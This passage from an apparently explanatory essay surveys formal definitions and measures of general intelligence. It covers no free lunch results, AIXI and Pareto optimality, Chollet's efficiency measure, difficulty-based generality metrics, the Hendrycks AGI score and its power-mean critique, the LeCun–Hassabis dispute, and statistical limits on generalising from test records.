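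Legg and Hutter's own measure doesn't have this problem by default, since it gives simple environments more weight. Hibbard could not apply the proof to it directly, even with a specially chosen reference machine, because the finite version counts machines separately even when they behave identically, whereas Legg and Hutter count each behaviour once.

### What "best over all contexts" can mean

If no agent can succeed in every environment, a weaker goal is Pareto optimality. An agent is Pareto optimal if no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but Leike and Hutter proved that every agent is Pareto optimal over all computable environments, so the property does not distinguish AIXI from other agents.

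Their proof gives each agent what they call "buddy environments". Suppose a rival is said to beat an agent that always does nothing. The two must act differently at some point, or they would get the same rewards. Some environment reproduces everything up to that point, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent does nothing at that point and 0 forever if it does anything else. The do-nothing agent beats its rival there. The environment is computable even if the agent isn't, because its program only has to store a finite history and one action.

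This is consistent with the patched predictor learning everything the original did and more, because Leike and Hutter count every reward, while the comparison of predictors ignored early mistakes. On a sequence of endless zeros, the original predictor is right from the start, but the patched version wrongly guesses 1 for the first bit. The original therefore does slightly better in that environment, so the patched version doesn't dominate it.

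Leike and Hutter go through the other meanings that theorists have given to "best".

| Meaning of "best" | Result over all computable environments |
|---|---|
| Earns as much as possible in every environment | No agent does |
| Is Pareto optimal | Every agent is |
| Has the highest weighted total | The answer depends on the reference machine |
| Eventually acts as well as possible in every environment | No agent does |
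| Eventually acts as well as possible in every environment, on average over time | An agent called BayesExp does, but AIXI doesn't |

Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, which is like AIXI but explores more, is the nearest thing here to an agent that succeeds everywhere. Its standard of success is odd, though, because it compares the agent only with what is still possible. An agent that has fallen into hell, where no action can improve its outcome, meets the standard perfectly. BayesExp also has to keep trying actions that it considers very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. Few people would call this the highest form of intelligence, and Leike and Hutter leave open what a good criterion would be.

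### Whether every problem should count equally

The usual reply to the no free lunch theorem is that equal weighting is unreasonable. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam’s Razor in Supervised Learning*, give the example of someone who has seen a blue sky for 1,000 years. If every sequence of colours is equally likely, the sky is as likely to be green tomorrow as blue. Equal weighting therefore amounts to assuming that nobody can learn anything from experience, so it is not a neutral assumption.

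Wolpert claimed that nobody can justify preferring one method to another without making assumptions about the world, and emphasized in the 1996 paper that this was not a claim that all methods work equally well in practice. The theorem gives all problems equal weight, an assumption it can't itself justify. Wolpert defended the assumption by arguing that, among all possible weightings, as many favour method A as favour method B, so equal weighting is the average case. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this argument treats all weightings as equally important, which needs a justification just as much as treating all problems that way. They also see no good reason to suppose that problems arise according to some fixed probability.

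Sterkenburg and Grünwald keep a weaker conclusion that needs no weighting. For any method that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and another method does well. They add that many standard methods don't work from data alone. The user also supplies a model, which is a set of hypotheses, and the method picks the one that makes the fewest errors on the data. If the examples are independent draws from one source, the method's expected error exceeds that of the best hypothesis in the set by at most √(ln N / 2n), where N is the number of hypotheses and n the number of examples. With 1,000 hypotheses and 10,000 examples, that is about 2 percentage points. A method that picked the hypothesis with the most errors would come within the same margin of the worst one.

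This is a good reason to prefer the sensible method once the model is fixed, but it doesn't help anyone choose a model. If every hypothesis in the set is wrong half the time, the method will be wrong about half the time too. Such a method can be useful almost anywhere, but only if someone supplies a suitable model in each place. When an engineer does that, part of the success comes from the method's context.

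### Giving simple problems more weight

Lattimore and Hutter replace equal weights with weights that favour simple problems, much as Legg and Hutter do for environments. They prove that some learner then has an expected error below one half on yes-or-no problems, if there are enough cases and it has seen all but a fixed number of them. As in the example with the three days, the function "always yes" is so simple that it keeps a noticeable share of the weight however many cases there are, so a learner can lower its expected error by guessing that it is the true function. Lattimore and Hutter call the result "extremely weak", since the advantage may be tiny.

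They get a more useful result for a learner that always chooses the simplest function that fits the examples. If its examples are a small, randomly chosen fraction θ of n cases, its error rate is at most about 2K/(nθ), where K is the complexity of the true function in bits. With a million cases, a tenth of them used as examples, and a 1,000-bit function, the limit is about 2 per cent, ignoring some constants. The result holds for each simple function separately, so it doesn't depend on how often simple functions occur.

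A preference for simplicity is not enough, however, if all the training examples come from one part of the problem. Lattimore and Hutter imagine the 16 strings of four binary digits in numerical order, each labelled with its own first digit. The first eight are all labelled 0, so a learner that sees only those and chooses the simplest explanation will conclude that every string is labelled 0, and will get the other eight wrong. If its examples were chosen by tossing a coin, it would probably find the real rule.

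Like AIXI, this learner can't run on any computer, though compression programs can approximate the complexities it needs. Lattimore and Hutter call the preference for simplicity universal, meaning it favours no kind of structured problem over another. But the choice of reference machine affects which problems count as simple, especially when the problems are small.

### How simple real data are

Whether real problems are simple is partly an empirical question. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) compressed a collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes, including the program needed to unpack it. After they shuffled the data, the same method compressed it to 837 megabytes. If all datasets were equally likely, the chance of one as compressible as the original would be less than 1 in 10^(1.29 billion). Speech recordings also compressed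 better before shuffling, to 8.36 gigabytes rather than 9.69.

They also tested whether a learner built for one kind of data can handle another. They took tables of data on subjects such as advertisement clicks and airline delays, turned each column into a pixel, and gave the resulting images to a small network designed for pictures. Such networks detect patterns among neighbouring pixels, but here the neighbouring pixels were unrelated. The networks still did well on new cases, and a mathematical bound based on how far the networks could be compressed explained most of this performance.

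Language models favour simple sequences too. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, gave exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences that needed longer formulas. Goldblum and colleagues then had versions of GPT-2, an earlier model, produce 100-bit sequences, and measured each by the length of the shortest block that generates it by repetition. The average was 98.36 bits for purely random sequences, about 98.00 for untrained models and 46.34 for the largest trained model. The difference between untrained models and pure chance is very small, though statistically clear with 100,000 sequences of each kind, so nearly all of the preference for simplicity in this test came from training.

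Another experiment combined two image classifiers, with a penalty for relying on the larger one.

| Test | Small network | Large network | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small dataset, 10 classes) | 93.8% | 72.0% | 93.9% |
| CIFAR-100 (small dataset, 100 classes) | 75.2% | 48.1% | 72.0% |
| ImageNet (large dataset) | 69.8% | 81.1% | 81.1% |

The combination matched the better network on two tests and fell about three points short on the third. So a single learner can perform nearly as well as two specialists, at least when all the tasks involve classifying images.

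Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the no free lunch theorem has no direct bearing on building real systems. Their evidence against equal weighting is strong, but they concede that the pattern may not hold for all datasets. Researchers also tend to collect data in which they expect to find a pattern, so the datasets may be simpler than the problems an agent would meet elsewhere. Simplicity alone doesn't guarantee success either. The diagonal argument shows that for every simple predictor there is a simple sequence it can't learn, so the learner and the data have to be simple in compatible ways.

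The range of cases that actually come up matters, as well as how simple they are. Under one standard version of the theorem, any learner can fail badly unless it has seen a number of examples comparable to the number of possible cases. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) shows that this no longer follows if some cases are known to be much more common than others. The number of examples that suffices then depends on Rényi entropy, a measure of how evenly probability is spread across the cases. If there are a million possible cases but a thousand of them make up nearly everything that occurs, a learner may need closer to a thousand examples than a million.

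### Learning which problems to expect

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) show in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that experience alone can't teach us which problems to expect. Each past problem can be treated as an example and the next problem as an unseen case. If every series of problems has the same weight, the same counting proof applies, and past problems give no information about the next one.

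Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model of evolution. Each creature is born with a function that turns any whole number from 0 to 18 into another number in that range. A creature survives the day if it returns the number it is given. On the first three days the numbers are 4, 8 and 11, so every survivor gets those right. If the original population contained all possible functions equally, only 1 in 19 of the survivors will pass a test with the number 0 on the fourth day, the same fraction as without selection. The survivors do better only if the original population contained more creatures with simple functions, such as "return the same number". Ebtekar and colleagues think real evolution started with a similar bias towards simple functions, because molecules can form simple computing machines.

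Since simplicity depends on the reference machine, they favour programs that are short given the information the agent already has, which they call its information vantage point. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but someone with an internet connection can get it with a short command, and someone who has memorised the play needs only its title. They prove that a predictor that favours such programs does worse than a rival only to the extent that the rival's program already contains information about the data.

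This replaces success in every context with a more attainable goal, which is to do not much worse than any rival method one could actually have used. It doesn't guarantee success where every available method fails, and no computer can run the ideal predictor. Ebtekar and colleagues call this approach the only known answer to the problem of justifying a preference, although they name several of its critics. Sterkenburg and Grünwald would question whether anyone needs a general answer, since in practice each use of a method relies on its own local assumptions. If, as Ebtekar and colleagues hold, what counts as simple also depends on the files, tools and networks the agent can access, then even the best general-purpose predictor is relative to a context.

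*The Relativity of AGI* uses the no free lunch theorem to argue that any notion of general learning depends on how often each task comes up. The conclusion follows, but the theorem doesn't limit how broad the range of tasks can be. It also applies equally to people and machines, so it can't show that a machine must be less general than a human.

### Half of the functions, almost all of the weight

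The three-day example shows how little the theorems imply about contexts that actually occur. A learner that expects Wednesday's answer to match Tuesday's is right for exactly four of the eight functions. Every other learner that makes a definite prediction is also right for exactly four, however the functions are weighted, so no learner can succeed for all eight.

Now suppose that "always yes" and "always no" each come up 49 per cent of the time, and the other six functions share the remaining 2 per cent equally. The same learner is right 98.7 per cent of the time, while one that expects Wednesday to differ from Tuesday is right 1.3 per cent of the time. The theorems therefore allow an agent to succeed in nearly all the contexts it meets, even if it would fail in half of the possible ones. How often each context comes up is an empirical question that can't be settled by counting functions.

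## Definitions limited to a range of contexts, and the dispute over the word "general"

Since no agent can succeed in every possible context, several researchers define intelligence over a specified range of contexts. Some specify the range by naming the tasks, others by a level of difficulty or by what an educated adult can do. They disagree, sometimes rudely, about whether intelligence limited in this way should be called "general".

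### Learning efficiently within a stated scope

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, begins by objecting to tests of skill because developers can produce skill at any one task by building in the solution or supplying unlimited training data. He imagines a table that stores a good move for a huge number of game situations and treats each new situation like the most similar stored one. With enough data, it could master any video game and still be useless at everything else. He also cites a real program, OpenAI Five, which beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days of its public release.

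Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a stated scope of tasks. Each task in the scope contributes roughly

value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

and the system's intelligence is the average contribution. Priors are what the system knows about the task at the start, and experience is what practice tells it. Generalisation difficulty is how far the test goes beyond the practice.

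He measures the last three by the lengths of programs. Suppose the shortest program that does well enough in the test is 1,000 bits long, and someone who already has the system's starting state and the shortest program that was perfect during practice would need 400 more bits to write the test program. The generalisation difficulty is then 400/1,000 = 0.4. If two learners reach the same skill on this task with priors of 0.1, but the first needs experience of 0.4 and the second needs 0.9, the fraction is 0.4/(0.1 + 0.4) = 0.8 for the first and 0.4/(0.1 + 0.9) = 0.4 for the second. A chess program that starts with the whole solution has a generalisation difficulty of about zero, so chess adds almost nothing to its intelligence, however well it plays.

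These lengths are Kolmogorov complexities, so the formula needs a reference machine, as Legg and Hutter's does. But Chollet uses the lengths in ratios instead of exponents, and a few extra bits hardly affect a ratio of 400 to 1,000. A machine with a chess program built in would still spoil the measurement for chess, because the shortest solution would be only a few bits long.

Whoever applies the formula has to choose the scope and the value of each task, and Chollet calls the value of one scope over another "entirely subjective". He recommends human tasks because researchers can't yet meaningfully assess any others.

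He thinks human intelligence is general only in a limited sense, and compares it to physical fitness. He would expect people's scores on a varied set of athletic tests to correlate, which would reveal a general factor of fitness. Human bodies evolved for the savanna and can also climb Everest, but they can't survive on Venus. His evidence about the mind includes a puzzle in which people draw a route through a set of points. With few points, they quickly find a route close to the shortest. When researchers ask for the longest route instead, people do worse than they would by always going to the farthest point next.

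### Everything up to a level of difficulty

Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, limit the range by difficulty. They call an agent completely general if it can do every task up to some level of difficulty and none beyond it. They treat that level separately, as the agent's capability, so an agent can be completely general but not very capable.

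To measure both, they plot the agent's success rate against difficulty. Capability is the area under the curve. They then calculate M, the same area with each success multiplied by its difficulty, and define

spread = √(2M − capability²)

Generality is 1 divided by spread. They also give a version that runs from −1 to +1. Here are three imaginary agents, tested on problems with difficulties from 0 to 10:

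| Agent | Capability | M | Spread | Generality, from −1 to +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves everything up to 5 and nothing harder | 5 | 12.5 | 0 | +1 |
| Solves half the problems at every level | 5 | 25 | 5 | 0 |
| Fails everything up to 5 and solves everything harder | 5 | 37.5 | 7.1 | −1 |

An average score would not distinguish these agents if there were equally many problems at each level. Checking whether an agent does about equally well on every task is not enough either. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compare two agents that both average 0.625 over six tasks. The first gets some marks on every task, while the second fails two tasks completely. The second is more general by their measure, even though its task scores make it seem less so, because it does well on easy problems and fails on hard ones. The first gets every problem in one domain wrong, including the easy ones.

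They applied the measure to 496 people who each solved up to 23 mazes. The average generality was 0.31, and about 13 per cent of the people had a negative score, which means they tended to fail on the easier mazes. Capability and generality were almost unrelated (correlation 0.03). In a test of completing series of letters, two programs based on arithmetic progressions were very capable but less general than most of the 48 people. The programs solved some hard series with patterns that suited them but missed simple series with other patterns. But in a third test, simple learning programs were more general than people of similar capability.

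All these results depend on the scale of difficulty. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues allow difficulty to be measured by a property of the problem, such as the size of a maze, or by how many agents fail. If difficulty means how many people fail, multiplying ten-digit numbers mentally is hard and recognising a friend's face is easy, so a pocket calculator fails at an easy task because it can't recognise faces. But the multiplication is easy if difficulty means the number of steps a computer needs, and then people fail at an easy task. The measure doesn't require a weight for each domain, but someone still has to decide which problems are equally difficult.

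### The range of a well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a human being as the limit, defining an AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of ...". It divides this into ten broad abilities, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, adapted from a theory that psychologists developed from about a century of research on mental tests. Each ability counts for 10 per cent of the score. Physical skills don't count, and the standard is one proficient person, not the combined knowledge of educated people.

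OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 per cent. GPT-5 received full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable. They also warn that a system could score 90 per cent and still be badly impaired by a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing all ten scores with the total.

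Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to adding up the scores because strong abilities can then make up for missing ones. Fourati instead uses power means, which raise each score to a power p, take the average, and then undo the power. With p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as p falls, the weakest abilities matter more. The proposed "coherence" score is the average of these means over p from −1 to 1. Fourati worked from an earlier set of scores, in which GPT-5 had 58 per cent.

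| Way of averaging | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (p = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| p = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Coherence score | 7% | 24% |

So GPT-5 is more than halfway to AGI or less than a quarter of the way there, depending on how its scores for the same ten abilities are combined. The geometric mean is especially sensitive to very low scores. It multiplies the scores together, so GPT-5's zero for memory storage should make the whole result zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with a millionth of the human level, which produces the 16 per cent. Replacing them with 1 per cent of the human level would have produced about 39. Fourati also imagines a successor that differs from GPT-5 only in scoring 30 per cent for memory storage. This would add 3 points to the ordinary average but raise the geometric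 mean from 16 to about 55.

Fourati is right that a strength can't always make up for a weakness, but how much a weakness matters depends on the task. A system with no long-term memory may translate a page well but be very bad at managing a year-long project. An overall score therefore needs a weight for each ability and a rule for combining them, and the list of abilities doesn't determine either.

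### LeCun and Hassabis

The argument about the word "general" became public in December 2025, when Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that people use the term for human-level intelligence, although human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to humans. He gave the example of chess, which computers play far better than people because people don't have enough memory to search through the possible moves.

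Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in what it learns. But he described brains as approximate Turing machines, and said that such a general system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that people had invented chess with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

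Hassabis's theoretical claim does not distinguish between carrying out a program and discovering it. With unlimited paper and patience, a person could follow the instructions of any computer program, but working out the right program from observations is harder. If a brain works by computable rules, Putnam's diagonal argument applies to it, so there are computable patterns it would never discover by watching them unfold. Someone could still tell it the pattern, and people learn a great deal that way. Hassabis is therefore right about what people could in principle compute, but not about everything they could learn unaided.

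In a February 2026 paper, Goldfeder, LeCun and two colleagues set out LeCun's side more fully. They reply that even if brains are approximately Turing machines, which they think is far from obvious, real brains have limited time, memory and attention. People can therefore represent only an infinitesimal fraction of all possible functions, and they seem general to themselves because they can't perceive their own blind spots. People do have this limit, but so will every machine anyone ever builds. If it makes humans specialised, then everything is specialised, and the word no longer distinguishes a person from Deep Blue. The fraction of all possible functions that a system can represent is also a poor measure of its success in the contexts that actually occur.

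The paper also develops the chess argument. It claims that Magnus Carlsen, whom many people regard as the greatest player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, because it isn't particularly difficult to write a program that plays much better. In the terms of Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, this shows that humans have limited capability. It would count against human generality only if people could do other things at least as difficult as beating the program. The puzzle about the longest route is better evidence for LeCun's view, because a rule that fits in one sentence does better than people at it.

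### Three tests for a definition

Goldfeder and colleagues want a definition of AGI to serve as a goal for the whole field, so they require it to be feasible, internally consistent and assessable. They place the well-known definitions on their grid of doing against learning and of four scopes, and reject them. Four examples show the range:

| Definition | Do or learn | Scope | Objection |
|---|---|---|---|
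| Legg and Hutter | Do | All computable environments | Not feasible |
| Chollet | Learn | A stated scope, in practice human tasks | Not consistent |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Do | What a well-educated adult can do | Not consistent |
| OpenAI | Do | Most economically valuable work | Not consistent, and not assessable |

The paper lists OpenAI's definition twice, with a different objection each time. In one entry, it attributes the wording to OpenAI, whose charter contains it, and calls the definition impossible to assess. In the other, it attributes the wording to Morris and colleagues, who wrote a paper on levels of AGI, and calls the definition inconsistent.

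Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a fully general system is not feasible, based on the no free lunch theorem and an argument about energy. They take the theorem to mean that no single method works best for every problem, but one method could still work well on a great many problems. The theorem also assumes that all problems count equally, whereas Legg and Hutter's definition gives them different weights. It is even less relevant to a definition like Hendrycks and colleagues', which uses a finite list of tasks.

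The energy argument is that a system with finite energy could spend almost none on each of infinitely many tasks. This would follow if every task needed its own share, but one solution can work for many tasks. For example, the rules of long multiplication fit on a page and solve infinitely many problems. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves say that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share an underlying structure, and can do harm when they compete for the same capacity. Which happens depends on the tasks, so the argument can't rule out broad ability in advance.

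They are still right that nothing can succeed at everything. The two environments with opposite rewards for turning left and right prove this without the no free lunch theorem. But this doesn't make Legg and Hutter's definition infeasible, because the definition gives every agent a score and doesn't require any agent to succeed everywhere. Similarly, a temperature scale that starts at absolute zero is useful even though nobody can cool an object to that temperature. Goldfeder and colleagues' requirement that a definition be assessable is a better objection to Legg and Hutter, because no computer can calculate the score exactly.

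In ordinary English, something can be general without covering everything. A general hospital, for example, treats many kinds of illness but not all of them. Goldfeder and colleagues nevertheless regard "general in a limited sense", Chollet's description of human intelligence, as a contradiction in terms, arguing that a definition with a limited scope can't also define something general. A definition would be inconsistent if it required success at everything and then listed exceptions, but Chollet describes generality as a spectrum tied to a scope, and Hendrycks and colleagues state the range they mean.

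Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate the objection that this is only a quarrel about a word. They reply that words matter when they name the goal of an entire field, and that calling humans general has led researchers to aim at imitating humans, which they consider too narrow a goal. Their worry about the word's effects is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the definitions contradict themselves. Chen adopts Carnap's standards, which are more lenient. Carnap's example was the word "fish", which once covered whales too. Zoologists gave it a narrower meaning because that was more useful to science, and Carnap accepted considerable differences from ordinary usage for such gains. By his standards, the question is whether a limited sense of "general" is exact and useful.

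### The proposed replacement

Goldfeder and colleagues propose to replace AGI with superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI). An SAI can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to perform useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure progress by how fast a system learns new tasks. An SAI need not be a single model, and they expect the best results from specialised parts working together. They cite AlphaFold, which greatly improved predictions of protein structure with a design and training specific to that problem. They doubt that a system that also had to fold laundry would predict structures as well.

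Speed of learning is easier to test than a complete list of skills, but the result depends on which tasks are chosen. If one system learns chess in an hour and contract law in a month, and another does the reverse, which one ranks as faster depends on how much weight each subject gets. Goldfeder and colleagues count tasks beyond human reach only if they have "utility", which they leave others to define. Measuring speed alone also brings back the problem that Chollet tried to solve. A system with the answers built in seems to adapt instantly, and one with a thousand times the data or computing power may seem to learn faster without being a more efficient learner.

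They say their definition is closest to Chollet's, but they reject his advice to measure progress against humans. Their definition still refers to humans, since an SAI must be able to exceed them at everything they can do. That range of tasks is at least as broad as the one Hendrycks and colleagues chose, and the standard is higher, although an SAI may learn the tasks instead of knowing them from the start. If "anything a well-educated adult can do" is a workable scope for SAI, it is hard to see why it would not be workable for AGI.

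### More general without a single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel understand intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and call it more general the broader the range of goals and environments. They see no sharp boundary between narrow and general intelligence, so they reject the idea that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it. They also hold that intelligence has no single scale, because nobody can list and weight all the goals and environments without making arbitrary choices. If one model gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, another that is about equally plausible will give a very different figure.

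One of their examples is vision. Making out objects in a cluttered room requires very complex processing, but it is not obvious that this should be combined in one score with solving verbal puzzles. Leaving vision out would ignore a large part of what most people's minds do. They also ask why humans should be the standard of general intelligence when apes presumably have it too, even though apes are bad at spelling. They call AI "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman abilities with failures that few people would make, and they expect this to continue.

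*Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, answers its title question with a plain yes and puts more emphasis on how large some of the differences are. A peregrine falcon can dive at 240 miles per hour and a sperm whale can dive miles below the sea, but humans in machines have flown faster and dived deeper, even though their ancestors rarely faced an engineering problem harder than making a spear. The page's explanation is that humans can learn more kinds of things than other animals can, though not everything. It compares Alice, who memorises each route she needs in a new town, with Beth, who studies the map. Alice may be quicker on her usual routes, but Beth can drive anywhere in town and could even help to plan a new town.

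The page acknowledges that there is no mature formal theory of generality and no agreed way to count environments and challenges. Its example of flying and diving also gives individual minds too much credit, because part of that versatility comes from knowledge that societies accumulate over generations. No one person could invent and build a submarine from nothing, just as none of Franklin's men could invent Netsilik seal-hunting in two winters.

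Games are a clearer case because programs can be compared on the same games. Deep Blue could play only chess, whereas a variant of the algorithm that first mastered Go later broke records in chess and did very well at Atari video games. This is some evidence that specialists don't always win. But engineers trained the algorithm separately for each game, so the learning method was more general than any player it produced.

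Humans can be more general than a chess program even if there is no single scale of generality. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that chess machines are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric". Suppose a generalist scores 0.7 in nine domains and 0.1 in a tenth, and a specialist scores 0 in the nine and 1 in the tenth. The specialist has the higher weighted average only if the tenth domain has more than about 44 per cent of the total weight. Few people would give it that much, so people can agree that the generalist ranks higher without agreeing on the exact weights. But if two systems have broad but different strengths, a small change in the weights may reverse their order.

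Even the easy comparison depends on how one divides the domains. Someone who counted every chess opening and endgame as a separate domain could weight all domains equally and still give chess most of the total weight. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection applies to the choice of how to divide the domains as much as to the choice of weights.

The choice would matter less if an agent that was better in one domain was usually better in the others too. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think the correlations between abilities are often weak, especially across species. They allow that IQ scores may correlate with some wider set of abilities in humans, but see no reason to assume the same connection in a machine.

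## What success in tested contexts implies about untested ones

A test record covers only the contexts in which someone has tried the agent. What it implies about other contexts depends on how they are related to the tested ones, so it implies nothing if that relation is completely unknown. The record can imply a great deal if the tested contexts are a random sample of the ones that matter, and how much can be calculated with a formula.

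### No known link between old and new contexts

Suppose an agent has succeeded in 1,000 contexts. We can always describe a second agent that behaves identically in those contexts and fails in all others. The record fits both agents equally well, so the record alone is no reason to expect success in a new context. The no free lunch theorem gives a similar result by counting.

Whether success in tested contexts implies success in untested ones is a version of the problem of induction, which David Hume raised in 1739. Bread has nourished people so far, and Hume asked what reasoning leads from this to the belief that the next loaf will. As Henderson explains in *The Problem of Induction*, the inference seems to need a uniformity principle, under which unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Hume thought that pure reasoning could not prove this principle, because we can suppose without contradiction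 that the course of nature changes. Experience could not support it either, since any argument from experience already assumes that the future will be like the past.

The same dilemma applies to abilities. A player could, without contradiction, win 1,000 games and lose all the rest. The fact that agents with long records have usually gone on succeeding doesn't resolve this, because applying that pattern to new cases requires the very assumption it is meant to support. The same problem affects the prediction that bread will nourish us because it has before, yet people still rely on that prediction. Anyone who makes predictions assumes some link between old cases and new ones, and different assumptions about that link support very different predictions.

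### New contexts from the same pool

Suppose a tester draws n contexts independently and at random from a pool, and people will later use the agent in contexts from the same pool. By a theorem called Hoeffding's inequality, one can then say with confidence 1 − δ that the agent's true success rate in the pool is at most this far below its rate in the test:

margin = √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

For 95 per cent confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3. With 1,000 contexts the margin is √(3/2,000), or about 0.039, so a success rate of 90 per cent in the test supports a true rate of at least about 86 per cent.

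| Contexts tested | Margin | True rate supported by 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39 points | at least 51% |
| 100 | 12 points | at least 78% |
| 1,000 | 3.9 points | at least 86% |
| 10,000 | 1.2 points | at least 89% |

The pool of contexts can be infinitely large, and nobody has to know how the agent works. Shieber uses similar reasoning to argue that a machine that passes enough random tests can't be a lookup table.

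The philosophers Donald Williams and David Stove thought they could solve Hume's problem of induction by reasoning that most large samples resemble the population they come from, so the sample in hand probably does too. Critics object that this works only if the sample is random. Defenders reply that we needn't know it is random, as long as we have no reason to think some members of the population were more likely to be included. We usually do have such a reason with tests of ability, so even the defenders' version is little help with most test records.

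Someone who always applies the formula will be right at least 95 per cent of the time, but a particular conclusion may deserve less confidence than that. Henderson cites the philosopher Ian Hacking's distinction between a method that is usually right and a conclusion that is credible on a particular occasion. If a million earlier trials have put the agent's true rate at 80 per cent, for example, a new result of 90 per cent is probably luck, and nobody should be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is above 86 per cent.

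The formula also holds only if the tester chose the agent before seeing the results. If someone tests 100 agents and reports the best, ln(1/δ) becomes ln(100/δ). The margin grows to about 6.2 points, so a score of 90 per cent supports a claim of a success rate of only about 84 per cent.

An average can also hide where the failures are. An agent with 90 per cent success may succeed nine times in ten in every context, or always succeed in nine contexts out of ten and always fail in the tenth. One trial per context isn't enough to distinguish these cases. In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) ask how many domains a learner must sample to do reasonably well in nearly every domain of the pool, not just on average. They assume that at least one rule available to the learner does reasonably well in every domain, for example with an error rate of at most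 30 per cent. Their learner picks the rule with the lowest maximum error across the sampled domains. They prove that if a set of rules is learnable within a single domain, by the usual standard of learning theory, then sampling a finite number of domains is enough. *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (2026) finds, however, that the number of examples per domain can't be arbitrarily small, even if the number of domains is unlimited.

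### Generality as an average over tasks

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose judging AI systems by an average of this kind instead of by tests of intelligence. They define generality as a model's expected performance on a task drawn from a distribution that specifies how often each task comes up. They reject two further assumptions. The first, stability, is that some fixed set of tasks will keep representing a system's ability. The second, realism, is that an underlying property, intelligence, produces a system's successes.

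They illustrate this with three engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. The first aims for good average performance across all three sports and succeeds. The second prepares a robot only for handball and badminton, and it fails at polo. The third looks for a general "athletic intelligence" and finds that the three sports make incompatible demands. The first robot can play polo because its engineer prepared it for polo, so in a fourth sport it would have no better guarantee of success than the robot prepared for only two.

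Dhar and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument, which treats evaluation as a problem of learning many tasks at once. They assume that the tasks are independent draws from Q and that the model gets m independent trials on each of n tasks. They first derive a limit on the difference between the test average and the true average. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it is

error ≤ 1/√m + 1/√n

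With 10,000 trials on each of 100 tasks, this comes to 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.11. They then replace the sum with 1/√(nm), which is only 0.001, and conclude that testing on n tasks reduces the error by a factor of √n, but this doesn't follow. Suppose a model always succeeds at half the tasks in Q and always fails at the rest. More than a third of the time, its average on a random sample of 100 tasks will differ from its true average by at least 5 percentage points, and repeating each task 10,000 times won't correct that.

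Their figure for a single task has a similar fault, because it treats results on one task as an estimate of performance on all tasks. By that reasoning, enough games of chess would establish Deep Blue's average over every task in Q. A Netsilik hunter who has caught 1,000 seals off King William Island also has a long record in roughly one context. The limit with two terms is a better argument for Dhar and colleagues' recommendation to test on many different tasks.

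They also adopt Hernández-Orallo and colleagues' measure of how success is spread over levels of difficulty, although they have just defined generality as an average. They say this measure stays stable when the mix of tasks changes, but the success rate at each level is itself an average over Q, so it can change too.

Their main omission is where Q comes from. They ask for a "diverse and representative sample of tasks" but don't discuss who decides what it should represent, or how informative the old results remain once Q changes. Giving up realism also has a drawback. One can estimate a model's average performance over Q without knowing why it succeeds, but for tasks outside Q, the reason for its success may be the only basis for predicting how it will do.

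### When the pool changes

Suppose the agent moves to a pool with the same contexts in different proportions, and no context is more than B times as likely in the new pool as in the old. Each context in which the agent fails comes up at most B times as often, so the agent's failure rate can rise at most B-fold. The test on 1,000 contexts supported a failure rate of at most about 14 per cent in the old pool. That limit rises to about 42 per cent if B is 3, and it exceeds 100 per cent if B is 8, so the test no longer limits the failure rate.

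This is a worst case, in which all the failures are in the contexts that become most common. Suppose a delivery robot makes 10 per cent of its trips at night. It fails on 40 per cent of night trips and 2 per cent of day trips, so its overall failure rate is 5.8 per cent. If night trips increase to 30 per cent of the total, B is 3 and the limit is 17.4 per cent, but the actual rate is 13.4 per cent.

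Anyone who knows the ratio of each context's new frequency to its old one can calculate the actual success rate by weighting the old results by those ratios. *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) describes this as a typical strategy, but warns that people seldom know the true ratios and that the correction can be fragile even when the change in frequencies seems minor.

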